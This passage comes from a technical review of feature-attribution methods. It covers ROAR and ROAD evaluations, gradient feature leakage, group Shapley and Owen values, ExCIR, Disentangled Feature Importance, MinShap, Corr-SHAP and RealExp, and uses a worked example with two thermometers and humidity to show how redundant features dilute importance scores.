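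Removing pixels can also create new information. If an attribution map selects exactly the pixels that form a handwritten 7, removing them leaves a 7-shaped hole, and a retrained network can learn to recognize the digit from that hole. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this leakage strongly affects test results. Their alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), fills the gaps using a linear formula with added noise, which makes the shape harder to detect. ROAD doesn't require retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99%. Results from different versions of the test also agree more closely.

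ROAD does not eliminate the effect of redundancy, because a filled-in pixel can recover much of the information it shares with its neighbours. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* reports that blurring and taking local maximums also improved most ROAD results. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes comparing attribution methods across several test settings. This guards against conclusions that depend on one arbitrary setting, but a bias shared by all the settings would remain.

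### Gradients that highlight an uninformative block

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, modified ROAR to test whether pixels with large gradients are more useful than pixels with small ones. They trained one network on only the highest-ranked pixels and another on only the lowest-ranked, then subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A random ranking gives a difference of zero on average, and a negative difference means the lowest-ranked pixels were more useful.

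Across four image data sets, ordinary networks sometimes failed this test badly, although a simple network trained on photographs of house numbers passed at every level. Networks with adversarial training did reasonably well throughout. These results support the earlier finding that ordinary gradients can be poor guides to useful pixels, but redundancy also affects this test. In the example with 2·A + B, the highest-ranked feature is B, which explains 20% of the variance, and the lowest-ranked is a copy of A, which explains 80%. The difference is therefore negative even though the Shapley values are exact.

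To avoid depending on retrained networks, Shah and colleagues also built images in which they knew where the useful information was. Each image has a handwritten digit, which determines the class, either above or below a square pattern that is the same in every image. Gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both the digit and the pattern, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

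Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the gradient for one image highlights places where other images contain useful information. They prove that it occurs for very wide networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the data. To see how it can happen, suppose a linear model applies the same weights w to both blocks and adds the results, and their weighted sum over the square pattern is zero. The pattern then contributes nothing to any prediction, but the gradient is w in both blocks of every image.

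The gradient correctly describes the model, since drawing part of a digit over the square pattern would change the output. It misleads only a reader who wants to know which block determined the prediction. Input × Gradient is better for this purpose in this linear case because its scores over the square pattern add up to zero, although individual pixels there can still have large positive and negative scores.

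## Grouping, decorrelating and selecting features

Several of these tests gave misleading results because they treated overlapping features as separate. Besides averaging over retrained models or changing how a network trains, an analyst can change what gets a score by grouping, transforming or dropping features.

Suppose a model predicts how warm a day feels by adding the temperature to 0.8 times the humidity. Temperature and humidity are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Two thermometers measure the temperature and always agree. When temperature and humidity both equal 1, temperature raises the prediction by 1 and humidity by 0.8. Conditional Shapley values give each thermometer 0.5 and humidity 0.8, so humidity ranks first even though it has the weaker effect.

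### Scoring a group as one feature

Group Shapley values treat the two thermometers as a single player, so the value function is given both readings or neither. The group then scores 1 and humidity 0.8, which corrects the ranking. The result is the same whether the model's weights on the thermometers are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) or (3, −2), and the marginal and conditional versions agree. So the group score doesn't show that a model with weights (3, −2) would fail badly if one thermometer broke.

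The Owen value also gives each member of a group its own score. It averages a feature's contributions over only those orders in which each group's members are consecutive. The members' scores add up to the group's Shapley value. Each thermometer still gets 0.5, so a reader has to look at the group total to see that temperature matters more than humidity.

Owen values differ from ordinary Shapley values when groups interact. In the earlier model 6·A·B, grouping B with its copy C restores the score that A had before the analyst added the copy:

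| Conditional scores | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding the copy | 3 | 3 | – |
| Shapley values with the copy | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Owen values with B and C grouped | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The correction works only if redundant features are grouped together. Suppose one device contains the second thermometer and the humidity sensor, and the analyst groups features by device. The conditional scores are then 0.5 for the first thermometer and 1.3 for the device. Both scores are correct for that grouping, but neither measures the effect of temperature.

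The same correlations can produce different groups, depending on the clustering rule. If x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.85, as do x2 and x3, the correlation between x1 and x3 might be only 0.72. With a cutoff of 0.8, one common rule puts all three in the same group because each is linked to a neighbour. Another requires every pair to pass the cutoff, so it separates x1 from x3. A group's size can also affect its rank. Ten independent features that each raise the prediction by 0.15 would score 1.5 as a group and outrank temperature, although each of them alone would rank last.

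Explanations of images and text require the same choice, because a single pixel or word rarely means much alone. Analysts usually score regions or phrases, which group neighbours. But redundant evidence can be far apart. The two sentences in the earlier prompt stating that a meeting is on Tuesday might be on different pages. Scoring each paragraph as a unit would leave them in separate groups, where they would still mask each other.

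### A correlation score for groups

Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, propose a score called ExCIR and a version for groups called BlockCIR. ExCIR subtracts a central value from the feature and from the model's output, the midpoint between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and multiplies the results in each row. If N is the sum of these products and D is the sum of their absolute values, the score is

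½·(1 + N/D).

It is 1 if the feature and the output are always on the same side of their central values, 0 if they are always on opposite sides, and 0.5 if the positive and negative products balance. BlockCIR sums N and D over all members of a group before calculating the ratio.

If temperature and humidity are normally distributed, each thermometer scores 0.96 and humidity scores 0.91, so the ranking is right even without grouping. ExCIR avoids dilution because it measures each feature's relationship to the output separately, as an activation pattern does. For the same reason, it gives 0.96 to a thermometer that the model ignores.

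BlockCIR gives the pair of thermometers 0.96 as well, because a group's score is a weighted average of its members' scores. A large group therefore can't rank first just because of its size, but adding a noise feature pulls the score towards 0.5. Groups whose members move in opposite directions are a bigger problem. An instrument that records the temperature with its sign reversed scores 0.04 alone, and grouping it with an ordinary thermometer gives 0.5, the same as pure noise, so the analyst has to align the signs first. Converting one member of a mixed group to larger units also changes the score, by giving that member more weight in the average.

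The experiments covered 29 data sets but mainly tested speed. Using 20–40% of the rows usually gave nearly the same top features as using all of them and was three to nine times faster. The evidence for grouping comes from one data set of correlated genes, where BlockCIR kept most of the leading features. When Sengupta and colleagues kept only the top eight features from each method, accuracy averaged 62% with ExCIR's features, the lowest of seven methods, and 77% with those from permutation importance. They also report that ExCIR fails to detect some non-linear relationships.

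### Making the features independent

Disentangled Feature Importance (DFI), the method of Du and colleagues, replaces the features with independent ones, scores those, and transfers the scores back:

1. Standardise the features and pair the data with points drawn from independent standard normal variables, called latent features. The pairing keeps paired points as close together as possible on average, with a little randomness so that a unique solution exists.
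2. Score each latent feature by the variance that remains in the prediction when all the other latent features are known.
3. For each original feature, multiply every latent score by the squared rate at which the original feature changes with that latent feature. Add up the results.

If the original features are normally distributed and the added randomness is negligible, the first step multiplies them by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix. For two thermometers with correlation 0.9, this gives

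x1 = 0.847·z1 + 0.531·z2

x2 = 0.531·z1 + 0.847·z2

where z1 and z2 are independent. Suppose the model uses only the first thermometer, so that it predicts x1 + 0.8 times the humidity. The latent scores are 0.847² = 0.718 for z1, 0.531² = 0.282 for z2 and 0.64 for humidity. Transferring them back gives x1 a score of 0.718² + 0.282² = 0.595 and x2 a score of 2·0.718·0.282 = 0.405.

Humidity still ranks first, so this kind of decorrelation doesn't prevent dilution. For a linear model with one correlated pair of normally distributed features, the DFI scores are exactly the Shapley shares of the explained variance. Each thermometer's score approaches 0.5 as the two thermometers become exact copies.

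An example from Du and colleagues seems to contradict this, because two exact copies each get full credit for their shared signal. The example uses a different transformation, in which one latent feature is the shared signal and the other is unrelated noise. Their framework also covers transformations that take the features in sequence, where the first latent feature is one of the originals and the next is whatever the second original adds. The choice affects the ranking:

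| Transformation | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Score of humidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest independent features | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.64 |
| Sequence starting with x1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Sequence starting with x2 | 0.692 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

Both sequences put the thermometers above humidity, but the last one ranks the unused thermometer first. The scores in the last two rows also add up to more than the explained variance of 1.64. Du and colleagues accept that the transformation is part of the definition and recommend reporting it.

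A DFI score measures how much of the predictable variation in the target shows up in a feature. It doesn't measure whether a deployed model uses the feature, or whether the feature adds information beyond the other features. DFI also counts interactions more than once. If two independent features matter only through their product, each gets the full variance of the product.

DFI's main practical advantage is that it doesn't need a new model for each subset of features, which made it much faster than sampled Shapley values in the experiments. It also provides confidence intervals, though the usual ones fail when a score is close to zero. In a simulation where the target depended on the cosines of two correlated features, the DFI scores added up to about the right total, while the estimated Shapley values fell well short. The shortfall is an estimation error, since exact Shapley values add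 up to the explained variance by definition.

Du and colleagues also applied DFI to 611 samples of HIV with 832 features, to find out what makes the virus resistant to an antibody. They found 30 features with scores significantly above zero. The leading groups described the site where the antibody binds and the sugar molecules around it, in line with an earlier analysis that used a different measure. Nobody knows the correct scores for these data, and Du and colleagues warn that the transformation is hard to estimate when there are more features than samples, as there are here.

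### Dropping features before training

An analyst can instead train the model without the second thermometer. The first thermometer then scores 1 and humidity scores 0.8, which correctly describes the new model. But if the first thermometer breaks, the model has no other source for the temperature.

If redundancy makes explanation methods disagree, dropping redundant features should make them agree more. Dietz, Schleicher and colleagues (2025) tested this in *I Choose You* on models that detect attacks on computer networks. They chose ten features with each of six selection methods, trained a random forest and a neural network, and compared the explanations from SHAP and LIME. Their main measure was how many of the five highest-ranked features SHAP and LIME shared, counting a feature only if both gave it the same sign.

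The first experiments used artificial data with five informative features and up to 50 extra ones. When the extra features were exact duplicates, clustering correlated features and keeping one from each cluster worked best. Choosing the features most strongly related to the target did worse than choosing at random, because it tended to keep one strong feature and its copies. When the extra features were noise, clustering did worse than using every feature, because each noise feature formed its own cluster and could be selected.

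On three real data sets, the gains were mostly small and no selection method was consistently best. On the data set with the most features (about 70), selecting features by how much they improved the splits in a decision tree raised agreement most for the neural network, but lowered its performance by about 5%. On another data set, SHAP and LIME already agreed well, and selection sometimes made them agree less.

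Even the gains are hard to interpret, because agreement rises by chance when there are fewer features. Two random lists of five features share 2.5 on average if there are ten to choose from, but 0.36 if there are 70. Agreement also doesn't mean the explanations are useful. When the extra artificial features were informative, selecting features at random gave the best agreement on the order of the top features, although the resulting models were much less accurate.

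A feature that nearly duplicates another can still contain information the model needs. Dietz and colleagues showed this with two highly correlated features, one linear and one exponential, whose sum was the target. Linear regression had a mean squared error of 0.53 with the first feature alone, 69.8 with the second alone and 0 with both.

A dropped copy may also matter for reasons other than prediction. Two genes may always vary together even though only one causes a disease, and the analyst can't tell from the data which one it is. If the analyst drops the causal gene, a report that lists only the selected features could lead a researcher to ignore it. Listing each dropped feature next to the one kept in its place would reduce this risk.

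### MinShap

Zheng and Raskutti's MinShap identifies features that add nothing once the others are known. It uses each feature's smallest contribution over all orders in which features can be added, instead of the average. In their example of a chain from X1 through X2 and X3 to the target, the smallest contributions are 0, 0 and 1, so MinShap keeps only X3.

In practice, the algorithm samples random orders of the features, trains a model as each feature is added, and records how much that feature reduces the error. It keeps a feature if its smallest reduction is above a threshold of about 2.4 estimated standard errors at a 5% significance level.

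The guarantee requires null monotonicity, which means that a feature that adds nothing to some set of features also adds nothing to any larger set. The smallest contribution is then zero exactly when the leave-one-out score is zero. With perfect estimates, MinShap therefore keeps the same features as leave-one-out with retraining, and copies still mask each other, so both thermometers score zero and only humidity remains. The analyst can avoid this by dropping one feature at a time and recalculating, because once one thermometer is dropped, the other's smallest contribution is 1.

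Null monotonicity also fails for features that are useful only in combination, such as the two coins in the earlier interaction example, so MinShap would drop both coins. It would drop a suppressor for the same reason. Zheng and Raskutti rule out these cases by assuming that the target doesn't influence any feature and that effects don't cancel by coincidence. The suppressor example violates the first assumption, because the temperature being predicted influences the thermometer's reading.

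Zheng and Raskutti measured stability as the average overlap between the sets of features selected in repeated simulations, where 1 means the sets are identical. In four kinds of simulation with 3,000 rows and 20 features, MinShap scored between 0.78 and 0.98, compared with 0.67 to 0.74 for leave-one-out. But repeating leave-one-out on random halves of the data, and keeping the features selected most often, raised its range to 0.72–1.00. MinShap's clearest advantage over this repeated version was that it ran faster.

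A stable selection can still leave out useful features. On California house price data, MinShap with a random forest selected the same three of the eight features every time. Leave-one-out kept seven, and the mean squared error was lower with those seven (0.320) than with MinShap's three (0.346). MinShap also tended to miss real effects in small samples.

### Changing the sampling or the credit rule

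Corr-SHAP changes how an analyst estimates Shapley values but not what they measure. El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues (2026), in *Corr-SHAP*, describe three steps:

1. Fit a multivariate normal distribution to the features, using a covariance estimate designed to be stable in small samples.
2. Sample coalitions of features, choosing those with a lot of redundancy less often.
3. Weight each sampled coalition by its proper Shapley weight divided by the probability of sampling it.

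The third step compensates for the second, so with enough samples the scores approach ordinary Shapley values. The quantity Corr-SHAP estimates therefore still satisfies the Shapley axioms, and it is still subject to dilution under the conditional value function. El Hamdi and colleagues report scores close to those of Kernel SHAP, with lower variance and more stable rankings.

They also say that the method gives redundant features less weight without introducing bias. Their reweighting is generally unbiased only in the limit of many samples, and it can reduce the effective sample size. Suppose half of the total Shapley weight belongs to redundant coalitions, but only 10% of 1,000 samples come from them. The weights are then so uneven that the 1,000 samples are only as informative as about 360 equally weighted ones. Sampling these coalitions less often helps only if their contributions vary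 little. A normal distribution also misses some kinds of redundancy, such as a feature that is the product of two others.

RealExp, from *Explaining the Unexplained* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2024), changes the credit rule. It gives every pair of features a similarity s between 0 and 1. In each ordering of the features, it multiplies a feature's contribution by (1 − s) for every feature that comes before it, then averages over the orderings as usual.

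RealExp doesn't correct the ranking in the thermometer example. Under the conditional value function, whichever thermometer comes second already contributes nothing, so multiplying by zero has no effect and the scores stay at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. Under the marginal value function, a model with weights (0.5, 0.5) gives each thermometer a contribution of 0.5 in either position. RealExp removes that contribution when the thermometer comes second, so each thermometer's average falls to 0.25. The scores then add up to 1.3 instead of 1.8, and humidity is even further ahead.

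Jiang and colleagues give a second formula for the same method. It adds a feature's contribution on its own to a weighted average of its effects in pairs. Under the conditional value function, this formula gives each thermometer a score of 1 and humidity 0.8. This corrects the ranking, but the total is 2.8. The two formulas therefore define different scores, although the paper presents them as the same.

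Either way, RealExp violates efficiency, so a user can no longer read the scores as parts of one prediction. The first formula also violates symmetry, because two features with identical contributions can get different scores if one of them has a copy. It keeps linearity as long as the similarities are fixed, and a feature that never changes the value still gets zero.

For images, RealExp divides the image into regions, hides up to 30% of them at a time and trains an ensemble of decision trees to imitate the model's outputs. It then uses the trees to score the regions, so errors in the imitation add to any problem with the rule for assigning credit. Jiang and colleagues judge an explanation by how closely its ranking of regions matches an expert's. But if a model relies on the wrong part of an image, a faithful explanation should disagree with the expert.

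### Choosing a score for a purpose

As with the choice of value function, the suitable score depends on the purpose:

| Purpose | Suitable scores | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|
| Audit one deployed model | Marginal Shapley values for single features and for groups | They depend on predictions for unrealistic inputs, and group scores hide weights that cancel |
| Learn about the data | Conditional Shapley values or DFI, with totals for groups of overlapping features | Results depend on the groups or the transformation, and don't show which feature is the cause |
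| Choose measurements to collect | Leave-one-out with retraining or MinShap, dropping one feature at a time | Which copy survives is arbitrary, MinShap can miss features that work only together, and the model loses its backup |
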